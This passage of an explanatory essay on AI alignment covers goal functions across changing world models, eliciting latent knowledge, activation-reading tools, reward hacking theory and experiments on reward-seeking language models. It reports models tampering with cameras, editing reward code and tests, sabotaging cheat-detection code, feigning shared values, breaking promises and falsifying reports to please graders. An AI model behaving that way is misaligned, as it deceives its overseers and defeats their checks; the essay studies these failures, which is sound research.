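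*Ontology identification* first tries to adapt AIXI, whose hypotheses are arbitrary programs. The best hypothesis might simulate every atom in the world, but the designers would not know its format, so they could not write a rule for counting the diamonds in it. They would know only that its outputs represent the data from the agent's webcam. The agent could meet any goal defined on that data by faking the data, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent does.

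The essay then considers designers who know about atoms but not nuclei, and who allow only hypotheses that describe a universe of atoms in a fixed format. Each carbon atom is written as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. The goal function counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. This would work if atoms had no parts.

But the agent's experiments reveal nuclear and quantum effects, and none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. Its simplest hypothesis that predicts the results is that the universe contains an enormous computer, made of atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent comes to believe this and tries to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation. It is unclear what the agent would do in practice.

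Allowing the agent to believe in nuclei would not be enough to fix this, because the goal function would still count only indivisible carbon atoms, and a universe of protons, neutrons and electrons has none. Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure that it lives in such a universe and assigns a probability of one in a million to the universe with the giant computer. A factory that produced a trillion tonnes of real diamond would add nothing to its score. A plan that would add ten units of diamond in the universe with the computer would add 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 to its expected score, so the agent prefers that plan.

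A sensible agent would decide that "carbon atom" had meant a nucleus with six protons all along, and keep making diamond. The essay calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has a formula for it. Even a good formula would have to settle questions that the original goal left open. Carbon-14, for example, forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. It can be part of a diamond if the new function requires only six protons, but not if it also requires six neutrons. The choice makes little difference for diamonds, but the essay compares it to deciding whether a chimpanzee counts as a person, where the stakes are much higher. Someone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities has implicitly decided how much chimpanzees matter.

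New physics is an extreme case. A realistic agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything about their constituents, and that change alone could stop the designers' function from identifying diamonds.

The agent could ask its programmers what they meant, but it would first have to find them in its new model, which raises the same problem. The essay's more promising suggestion is to restrict hypotheses to causal models, such as the dynamic Bayesian networks that Hibbard's agent learns. Designers can then refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or describe a structure in which each unit is bound to four similar units in a tetrahedron and search for it again whenever the model changes. The first description also fits a photograph of a diamond placed in front of the lens. The second could fail because a causal network might represent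 the world only by simulating some other program, which would leave designers no better off than with AIXI.

### Carrying a goal from one model to the next

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, works through a method for very small models. He considers an agent that has just replaced its old model with a better one, but whose goal function still scores the states of the old model. In both models, each action leads from one hidden state to others, and each state produces sensor readings, both with certain probabilities.

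De Blanc leaves the goal function alone and translates the states. A map φ gives, for each new state s, the probability φ(t|s) that it corresponds to the old state t. The score of the new state is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t|s) · U(t), summed over all old states t.

A second map translates from the old model to the new one. Together, the two maps should let the agent use either model in place of the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would from the new model. Translated states should also produce nearly the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A program then adjusts the maps step by step to reduce the total.

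In de Blanc's example, the agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The table below shows approximately the best result from ten runs of the program. The last row is an added illustration, with a goal that scores the old places 0, 1, 2 and 3.

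| Place in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old place | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Score when the goal is the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score when places score 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

The agent's goal is still to stand at the right end, as common sense suggests. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. The program also found several solutions, so a single run may not find the best one.

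The method can also give partial credit for tampering. Suppose the old model has two states: the diamond is in the room and the camera shows it, or the diamond is gone and the camera shows an empty pedestal. The new model adds a third, in which the diamond is gone and a photograph of it covers the lens. If φ matched this state entirely to "gone", the old model would predict an empty pedestal with certainty while the new model predicts a picture of a diamond, so the divergence between their predictions would be infinite. To avoid this, the method must match the new state at least partly to "in the room", and the translated goal then gives a successful theft part of the score for a safe diamond.

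### The guarded diamond

De Blanc's method needs models that someone can write out as tables of probabilities, but a neural network's model is spread over millions or billions of weights. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies the problem for neural networks, using the example of the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond.

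One network, the predictor, learns to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose video will get a high rating. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false image, so that the predicted video looks perfect. But to predict that video, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

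Christiano and colleagues want to train a second network, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Reliable answers could supply the state that a goal function needs. The Alignment Research Center announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*, which describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's, and closely relates this difficulty to the diamond maximiser's problem.

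People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, for instance, the translator searches those points for the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe, and reports that. Both correctly report a theft that a person would notice in the video, but only the direct translator reports one that a person would miss.

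Mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 200 of 10,000 cases in a predictable way, a perfect direct translator disagrees with 200 labels, while a perfect simulator agrees with all of them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that when evaluators make mistakes an agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible under their feedback is a human simulator. Even if evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that cannot distinguish between equally capable agents may still produce the simulator.

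The theorem shows that honest reporting is not guaranteed, but not that it is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that the most natural way for a network to answer questions is to translate what it has already worked out, though they would not rely on this. Friedl and colleagues also cite a result that an agent which adapts well to every change in its environment must have learned how that environment works. A sufficiently capable agent should therefore contain a model accurate enough to be useful to read.

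Their proof assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so it does not address the diamond maximiser's problem. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in one's own model. A real designer might face both problems at once.

### Reading the state out of a network

The impossibility result concerns training that depends only on behaviour, so researchers have good reason to look inside the network. Bush and colleagues did this with probes, but only for concepts chosen in advance. Newer tools describe a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, in ordinary language. *LatentQA* trains a language model on generated question-and-answer pairs to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations.

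Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do not need such pairs. One network turns an activation into text, and a second is trained to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Both networks are rewarded when the reconstruction is accurate. In a pre-release safety audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the texts revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers corroborated these findings with other methods.

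The training target does not require the text to be true. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can check the descriptions directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Suppose the first network wrote "the diamond is safe" whenever the diamond was stolen, and "the diamond is stolen" whenever it was safe. The second network could learn this code and recover every activation perfectly. A complete reversal is unlikely, because both networks start as copies of a language model that already uses these words in their normal sense, but smaller errors are a more realistic worry.

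Such errors do occur. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported statements increase during training, and they developed a method that slows the increase. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared an autoencoder's text with a question-answering reader's answer about the same activation and found that the two shared only a minority of their concepts. At least one of them must have left out a good deal, even if neither was wrong.

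The evidence is more encouraging on whether a match holds as the model changes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reused autoencoders on lightly retrained versions of the models they were built for. Reconstruction quality fell noticeably only for the largest model. Light retraining is a milder test, though, than a discovery that changes what the world consists of according to the model.

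Researchers disagree about how much further this work can go. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a working hypothesis from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. By contrast, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully explaining how networks work to safety research likely to be useful within about 18 months. A full explanation has proved difficult, but turning activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

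These tools have made progress on the problem Hibbard left to an unspecified algorithm, since they can find some of what a model represents without a list of concepts written in advance. But researchers use them to inspect models, and using them in a goal function is harder, because the agent would search for plans that produce a good reading, including plans for which the reading is wrong.

### A test for attachment to the world

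One entry in the Alignment Research Center's contest for solutions to the SmartVault problem suggests a suitable experiment. *ELK prize results* describes pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer for both worlds in a pair, so it is right about exactly half of the worlds. A direct translator could be right about nearly all of them, because the predictor also receives the sequence of actions and may have worked out their effects.

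The pairs should involve kinds of tampering that the designers never used in training, because otherwise the reporter might only have learned to recognise familiar tricks. The experimenters would need to know the truth without relying on the camera, which is easy in a simulated vault. They should also alter the part of the network that the reporter reads and see whether the agent's plans change to match, as Bush and colleagues did with routes in Sokoban. If the plans do not change, the reporter may be reading something that the agent does not use.

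To test for shifting matches, researchers could let the agent discover that objects in the simulation have parts its first model lacked, then run the same tests without rewriting the goal. The last and hardest test would make the reporter's answer the agent's goal and let the agent search as widely as it can for high-scoring plans. The researchers would carry out the best plans in the simulation, including any that fool the camera, and count how often the diamond was still in the vault. If the goal referred to the diamond itself, that count would stay high as the search widened.

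## How much harm an error in the written goal function does

A goal function can refer to the right things in the agent's world model and still score them wrongly. A household robot might recognise every room but have a goal function that gives too much weight to a clean attic. The harm depends on the size of the error, what the robot can do, and how hard it searches for a high score.

### Judging in advance and judging as cases arise

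Suppose the robot throws out a pile of old newspapers while tidying. An owner who gives rewards can give a low one for this, even if they had never thought about the newspapers before. Someone who writes a fixed function has to decide beforehand how much the newspapers matter compared with a tidy room. Leaving the newspapers out of the function gives them a value of zero.

The same is true of everything else the robot could affect. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that designers could write down their preferences exactly if they had enough time. Before they start, the designers do not know which of the many possible functions is right, which the paper calls specification uncertainty. Reducing this uncertainty takes work, much of it on cases that never occur, whereas a person giving rewards has to judge only the cases that do occur.

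Judging in advance also has advantages. An agent with a written function can score a plan before carrying it out, whereas the owner's low reward comes after the newspapers have gone. The agent can also compare a million plans, far more than any person could review. Designers can test a written function before using it, and the agent has no judge to flatter or pressure.

The choice between settling every case in advance and consulting people later is separate from the choice between a reward signal and a goal function. A reward function written as a program also settles every case in advance, and a goal-function agent can consult people as it goes if it treats their answers as evidence about its goal.

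*AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces reward hacking mainly to flawed scoring rules and loosely built environments. Designers have to fix the first by rewriting the rules, and can fix the second by removing the bug that the agent exploited. Outside a game or simulation, they can remove few loopholes from the environment, so the goal function has to rule out more of them.

### Hackable pairs of functions

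Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when an improvement by one function could make things worse by another. Let J₁(π) be the total score that a policy π can expect from the intended function, and J₂(π) the total it can expect from the written one. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

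The written and intended goal functions are hackable if an agent could switch from one policy to another and thereby raise its score on the written function while lowering its score on the intended one. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are unhackable.

In the example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each function gives a value to each room, and a plan's score is the sum of the values of the rooms the robot would clean.

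| Intended values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Written values | Hackable? | Plans ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone (written 1, intended 1); bedroom and kitchen (written 0, intended 2) |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom (written 2, intended 2.5); kitchen alone (written 1, intended 3) |

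The designers can safely leave out the kitchen because it is worth no more than either of the other rooms. They cannot safely leave out the bedroom as well, because the kitchen and bedroom together are worth more than the attic. Rounding the values is safe in the third row, but not in the fourth, where the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms combined.

A hackable function does not always lead to a bad result. If the written values are 1 for the attic and 0 for each of the other two rooms, a robot with plenty of time might still clean all three, since cleaning the other two doesn't lower its total. The error matters if the battery lasts only long enough for either the attic or the other two rooms, because the robot then chooses the attic.

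These results also assume that the robot either cleans a room or does not. Suppose it can instead choose at random. In the first row, cleaning only the attic with probability 0.5 has an expected score of 0.5 under both functions. Cleaning only the kitchen with certainty scores 0 under the written function and 1 under the intended one. The functions rank these two policies in opposite order, so the pair is now hackable.

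Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their Theorem 1 covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can reach every state and has at least two actions. The score must depend only on the current state and action. A function is trivial if it gives all the available policies the same value, and two functions are equivalent if they rank those policies in the same order. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, the set also contains every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. If the set of available policies contains an open set, then any unhackable pair of non-trivial functions is equivalent.

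If the agent may use any policy, a written function is hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the intended function does or gives them all the same score. This still holds if designers consider only policies that score within a fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

The reason is that a policy's expected score is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F(s,a), summed over all states s and actions a.

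R(s,a) is the score for taking action a in state s, and F(s,a) is the number of times the policy is expected to do so, with later times counting for less. The policy's expected total score is the sum of R(s,a)F(s,a) over all states and actions, so each choice of R defines a direction of change in the counts that raises the total fastest. If two choices of R have different directions, some small change in the counts raises one total and lowers the other. Such a change is always possible within an open set of policies.

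Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies and any intended function, there is a non-trivial written function that is unhackable but not equivalent to the intended one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The result has limited practical use because designers would need to know the intended function to check that the written one was unhackable.

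### The same result for both designs

Skalse and colleagues write about reward functions, but the theorem concerns only how two functions rank policies, so it applies whether the agent receives the score through a channel or calculates it. A goal function that gives the kitchen a value of 0 is hackable in the same cases as a reward function that does so.

An agent that plans with a learned world model has a second source of error, the model itself, whichever design it uses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a version of the theorem in which the function is correct but the model is wrong. In any set of policies that contains an open set, some policy does better than another in the model but worse in the true world, unless the policies have the same ranking in both or are all equally good in one of them.

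The paper also gives a limit on how large these reversals can be. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 per step, and the model's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than 0.001. If the agent in effect looks 10 steps ahead, its maximum score is 10, and the model cannot favour the worse of two policies by more than 0.1 when the other is truly better by more than 0.1. If it looks 100 steps ahead, the maximum score is 100 and the limit rises to 10. With the same model accuracy, the limit grows from 1% to 10% of the maximum score.

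### Why more optimisation first helps and then hurts

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of why a measure can be useful at first and harmful later.

Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its counts F(s,a), and all the possible points form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the written score fastest. If this direction is less than 90° from the one that raises the intended score fastest, both scores rise while the policy is inside the solid. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face. The new direction still raises the written score, but it may be more than 90° from the intended direction,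 in which case the intended score falls.

In a simplified case with two coordinates, suppose the robot can work up to ten hours a week. The written function gives 3 points for each hour in the bedroom and 2 for each hour in the kitchen, but the designers intended the reverse. The written score rises fastest if training adds three hours in the bedroom for every two in the kitchen.

| Stage of training | Bedroom hours | Kitchen hours | Written score | Intended score |
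|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten-hour limit reached | 6 | 4 | 26 | 24 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 30 | 20 |

Until the robot reaches the limit, more work raises both its written score and its intended score. After that, it can raise its written score only by moving hours from the kitchen to the bedroom, and each hour moved lowers its intended score by one point. The intended score does not always drop. If the intended values had been 3 for the bedroom and 2.5 for the kitchen, moving hours to the bedroom would have raised both scores.

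In a larger problem, the policy meets many faces and changes direction at each one, so further training brings more chances of a drop. The risk also increases as training continues, because each new direction raises the written score more slowly than the last and so is less closely aligned with it.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the effect of errors in the written function in small simulated environments, including grids, a path beside a cliff, branching trees and worlds with random rules. In each, they drew two scoring functions at random, treated one as the intended function, and blended the two to make ten written functions at increasing distances from it. They then trained policies with different amounts of optimisation. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the intended score rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Drops were larger when the written function was further from the intended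 one, and smaller for short-sighted agents. Because the functions were random, the 19.3% does not estimate how often real designers' mistakes have this effect. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues in which five of nine hand-designed written functions led to reward hacking.

### When to stop

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping before the intended score can fall. The designers supply an angle θ that they believe is at least as large as the angle between the two functions' directions. They stop training when

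gain in written score ÷ distance moved < sin θ × |R₂|,

where |R₂| is the length of the written function's direction vector. While the gain is above this threshold, every function within the angle θ agrees that the change is no loss. Below the threshold, at least one of them counts it as a loss.

In the ten-hour example, the angle is 22.6° and |R₂| is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.61, so the threshold is 0.385 × 3.61 = 1.39. The written score rises by 3.61 per unit of distance until the robot reaches the limit, and by 0.71 per unit afterwards. Because 0.71 is below the threshold, training stops at the limit, with six hours in the bedroom, four in the kitchen and an intended score of 24.

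The rule depends on the designers' estimate of θ. If they had believed the angle was at most 10°, the threshold would have been 0.63, and training would have continued until the intended score fell to 20. Even if the written function had been exactly right, stopping at the limit would have given up 4 of the 30 available points.

In the experiments, where the researchers knew the angle, the rule prevented every drop. But it lost an average of about 10% of the intended reward in the random worlds and about 44% beside the cliff. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

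### Mistaking a means for an end

People often value one thing because it leads to another, and a goal function that treats the first as valuable in itself can be especially harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that assumes she likes vegetables more will cook more of them, when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

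An example with three states shows how much damage a small confusion can do. The world has a common state, a means and an end, which score 0, −1 and a large number, M, respectively. When the agent tries to move from the common state to the means, it succeeds with only a small probability, ε. From the means, it can stay or move to the end. From the end, it always returns to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on takes about 102 steps per round, spends 100 of them in the common state, and scores 100 − 1 = 99. This policy is the best one and averages 0.97 per step.

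Suppose the written function is correct except that it gives the means a score of 5 instead of −1. Under the written function, a full round earns 105 points in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, but staying at the means forever earns 5 per step. The agent therefore goes to the means and stays there. Under the intended function, it scores −1 at every step, the worst possible average, and would have done better to remain in the common state.

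A much smaller error has the same effect. Under the condition in the paper's extended version (2025), the agent stays at the means if the means' score in the written function is above εM/(1 + ε), which is 0.99 here. A score of 1 is therefore enough to keep the agent there, even though the end scores 100. The written and intended functions then differ in direction by only about one degree.

Marklund and colleagues generalise this to functions that mix a state's own score with its value, which includes the later rewards it makes likely. However small the share of value in the mixture, the agent ends up with the worst average if M is large enough and ε small enough. This is possible because the agent can visit the most rewarding state only rarely, but can stay as long as it likes in a state that is bad in itself and useful only as a step towards that reward.

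Designers can cause the confusion themselves by adding points for progress, which often speeds up training. In one boat-racing game, they gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the boat learned to circle back and hit the same targets again without finishing the lap.

Learning the function from people's choices can also cause this error. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and the system assumes they prefer the clip with more reward. But people may also consider where each clip is likely to lead. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps from the same state, the system learns each state's value instead of its reward, given enough suitable comparisons. In the three-state world, an agent trained on that function stays at the means.

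An agent trained to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* behaved similarly. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and the learned function gave a high score for being near the top of the ladder. The trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward.

People who give rewards directly make the same mistake, which weakens the argument for having a person judge each case as it arises. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which people often rewarded an agent for a good action even if the action had not yet achieved anything. A person watching the game would eventually notice that the agent was stuck on the ladder and could stop rewarding it, but the agent might then find another intermediate step to repeat. Marklund and colleagues make this point with an imaginary AI therapist that keeps helping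 a patient resist a compulsion for one minute and never moves on to longer periods. Its provider could correct this behaviour and then find another like it.

They acknowledge that their main theorem applies only to the three-state world and that real learned functions are unlikely to fit their definition of the mixture exactly. Still, the result shows that designers cannot assume an error is safe just because it is numerically small.

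### The case that an imperfect function can be safe enough

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "strict, arguably too strict". Two functions count as hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite order, even if the difference in score is tiny or no agent would ever find the policies. The definition therefore includes harmless disagreements. For example, a dishwashing robot's function might give a low score to a policy that solves climate change, but the robot would never discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and wrote in 2022 that designers had usually been able to avoid hacking in practice. They also noted that nobody had rigorously established that a slight error in the function could be catastrophic.

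Other definitions depend on how much harm results. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the trained agent with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. For hacking to occur, the written function must correlate with the intended one under the base policy, as average speed correlates with shorter commutes, and optimising the written function must produce a worse intended score than the base policy does.

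In their paper on catastrophic performance, Marklund and colleagues use two reference values. The baseline value, V₀, is what the designers could expect if they deployed no agent. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is what they could expect from a course of events unrelated to human preferences, in which the benefits of past human work would mostly disappear. A result V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

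V ≤ η × V⊥ + (1 − η) × V₀.

In a grid example, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0. An agent that scores 7 does some harm but loses only about a tenth of the difference between them, whereas one that scores 3.9 loses half. By this standard, the robot that works ten hours in the bedroom does no harm, because its intended score of 20, though below the best possible 30, is well above the 0 its owners would get without a robot. Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not distinguish between a disappointing result like this and a disastrous one.

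Designers can also limit how hard the agent optimises, for example by using early stopping during training. Skalse and colleagues also mention quantilisers, which rank ordinary plans by the written function and pick one at random from, say, the best tenth. This makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it was among the ordinary plans, so a plan that people would almost never try remains rare.

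Another approach is to account for uncertainty about the function during training. Karwowski and colleagues show how to find the policy with the best worst-case score over all functions within the angle θ. In the ten-hour example, this policy spends six hours in the bedroom and four in the kitchen, and scores at least 24 on every such function of the same size. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of functions that correlate well enough with the intended one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to weaken training updates where the written function is likely to be wrong. Each method needs a reasonable estimate of how or where the written function might be wrong, which may not be available for cases the designers never considered.

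Revising the goal function frequently reduces reliance on the first estimate. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that trains until the stopping rule applies, then asks an expensive but reliable judge for a more accurate function and a smaller θ. They prove that if the judge's answers become accurate enough, training ends at the best policy under the intended function. In the ten-hour example, the robot would stop at a split of six hours and four, learn that the kitchen matters more, and end with ten hours in the kitchen and a score of 30. This combines judging in advance with judging as cases arise, because the judge has to answer only when the remaining possibilities would lead to different next steps.

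This reply is strong for systems that improve gradually under supervision. It is weaker for a goal-function agent that searches directly for the best plan, because that agent may go straight to ten hours in the bedroom, with no earlier stage at which anyone could stop it. Its designers would have to limit the search or give it a worst-case goal before switching it on. Revision also requires an agent that does not resist it and mistakes that people can undo, and the owner cannot get the newspapers back by sending the robot to the kitchen next week.

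## Whether trained language models pursue reward or something else

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as programming. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers, for instance by running tests on its code. The grader is the reward function, and the score that reaches the training algorithm is the reward signal. The trained model might pursue that score, a passing grade, the task itself or something else, and researchers have to run experiments to find out which.

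### What would count as evidence

Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the grader will test the program on five lists. The model writes a program that recognises those five lists and returns stored answers. The program earns full reward without sorting anything, but this does not show that the model pursues reward. The model might instead be pursuing a passing grade, treating the task as making the tests pass, or repeating a habit that training rewarded.

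A better test uses a case where the reward and the task require different actions, and the model has information showing that they differ. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a partly trained version of OpenAI's model o3. A user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should produce an even number, and answers 4.

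This resembles the choice in Turner's pizza test between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. But the researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, and the model may have read the block of data as an instruction that overrode the user's. Determining a model's motive requires many trials, with controls for other explanations.

### From flattery to editing the reward code

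Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether small forms of gaming lead to larger ones. They trained a language model at Anthropic on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In the first, the model got reward for agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could get reward by altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward, without having trained it to edit that code.

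The model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. In seven of these, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A control model, trained only to be helpful, never edited the code in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have edited the code about 137 times, so chance does not explain the difference. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

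The experiment shows that milder cheating can generalise to tampering with a reward function. It is weak evidence that the model was pursuing reward, because a planner that pursued reward and understood the code well would have edited the function nearly every time. The 45 cases could also come from a learned habit of changing any file that prevents a good score.

### The wider effects of learning to cheat

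In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model learns when training rewards cheating. They used either documents or instructions to tell a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's training process in which those methods worked.

The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave when no test was at stake. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of cases. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce this with an open programming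 environment modified to allow the same kinds of cheating.

Telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to cheat. The models trained with and without this instruction were both rewarded for the same kind of cheating, so reward alone did not determine what they learned. This fits Turner's view that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal. A pure reward maximiser would also have gained little from most of the misbehaviour, since the later tests did not reward it.

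### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most informative experiment so far is a joint project by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders and measured how far the models' behaviour changed to match.

The researchers could not rely on stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should follow users' wishes because graders would reward that. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented the preferences as facts. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the models had no AI behaviour to copy from them.

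A single new belief would give an ambiguous result. Programmers can build a list with a loop or with a shorter form called a comprehension. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts to use them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. The first learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the second learned the opposite. The measure is

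gap = R₁ − R₂,

where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of programs in which the first and second copies use comprehensions. If these are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that served users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero. When they average over different habits and tasks, the researchers compare log-odds instead of percentages, because a habit already near 0% or 100% cannot move much further.

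They applied this method to four stages of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The model had therefore become more sensitive to the grader specifically, rather than to authority in general.

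In a second experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its programming task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table compares how often each copy broke its promise with the rates expected under four simple motives.

| Motive or model | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
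|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the grader | Breaks the promise | Keeps it |
| Serving the leadership | Keeps it | Breaks the promise |
| Finishing the task regardless | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
| Being honest regardless | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| o3, early in training | 40% broken | 24% broken |
| o3, late in training | 87% broken | 9% broken |

Only the first motive fits both results for the late version. A model set on finishing its task would have broken the promise in both cases, and an honest model would have kept it in both. The difference between the results under the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points early in training to 78 late in training. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a test where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report.

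They also checked the method on models with known motives. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, though, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Redwood Research supplied two more models that it had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tests. After that training, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86 in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

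This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to what its grader rewards. The evidence comes from short tasks and a single training run of an older model, and it does not show how the model behaved after safety training. The invented documents might also have made one party more persuasive than another, but that would not explain why the gap grew across versions trained on the same documents.

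In the documents, the same answer earns both the reward signal and the grader's approval, so the experiment cannot show which of the two a model pursues. It also cannot show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding further modification. Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" for all of these motives.

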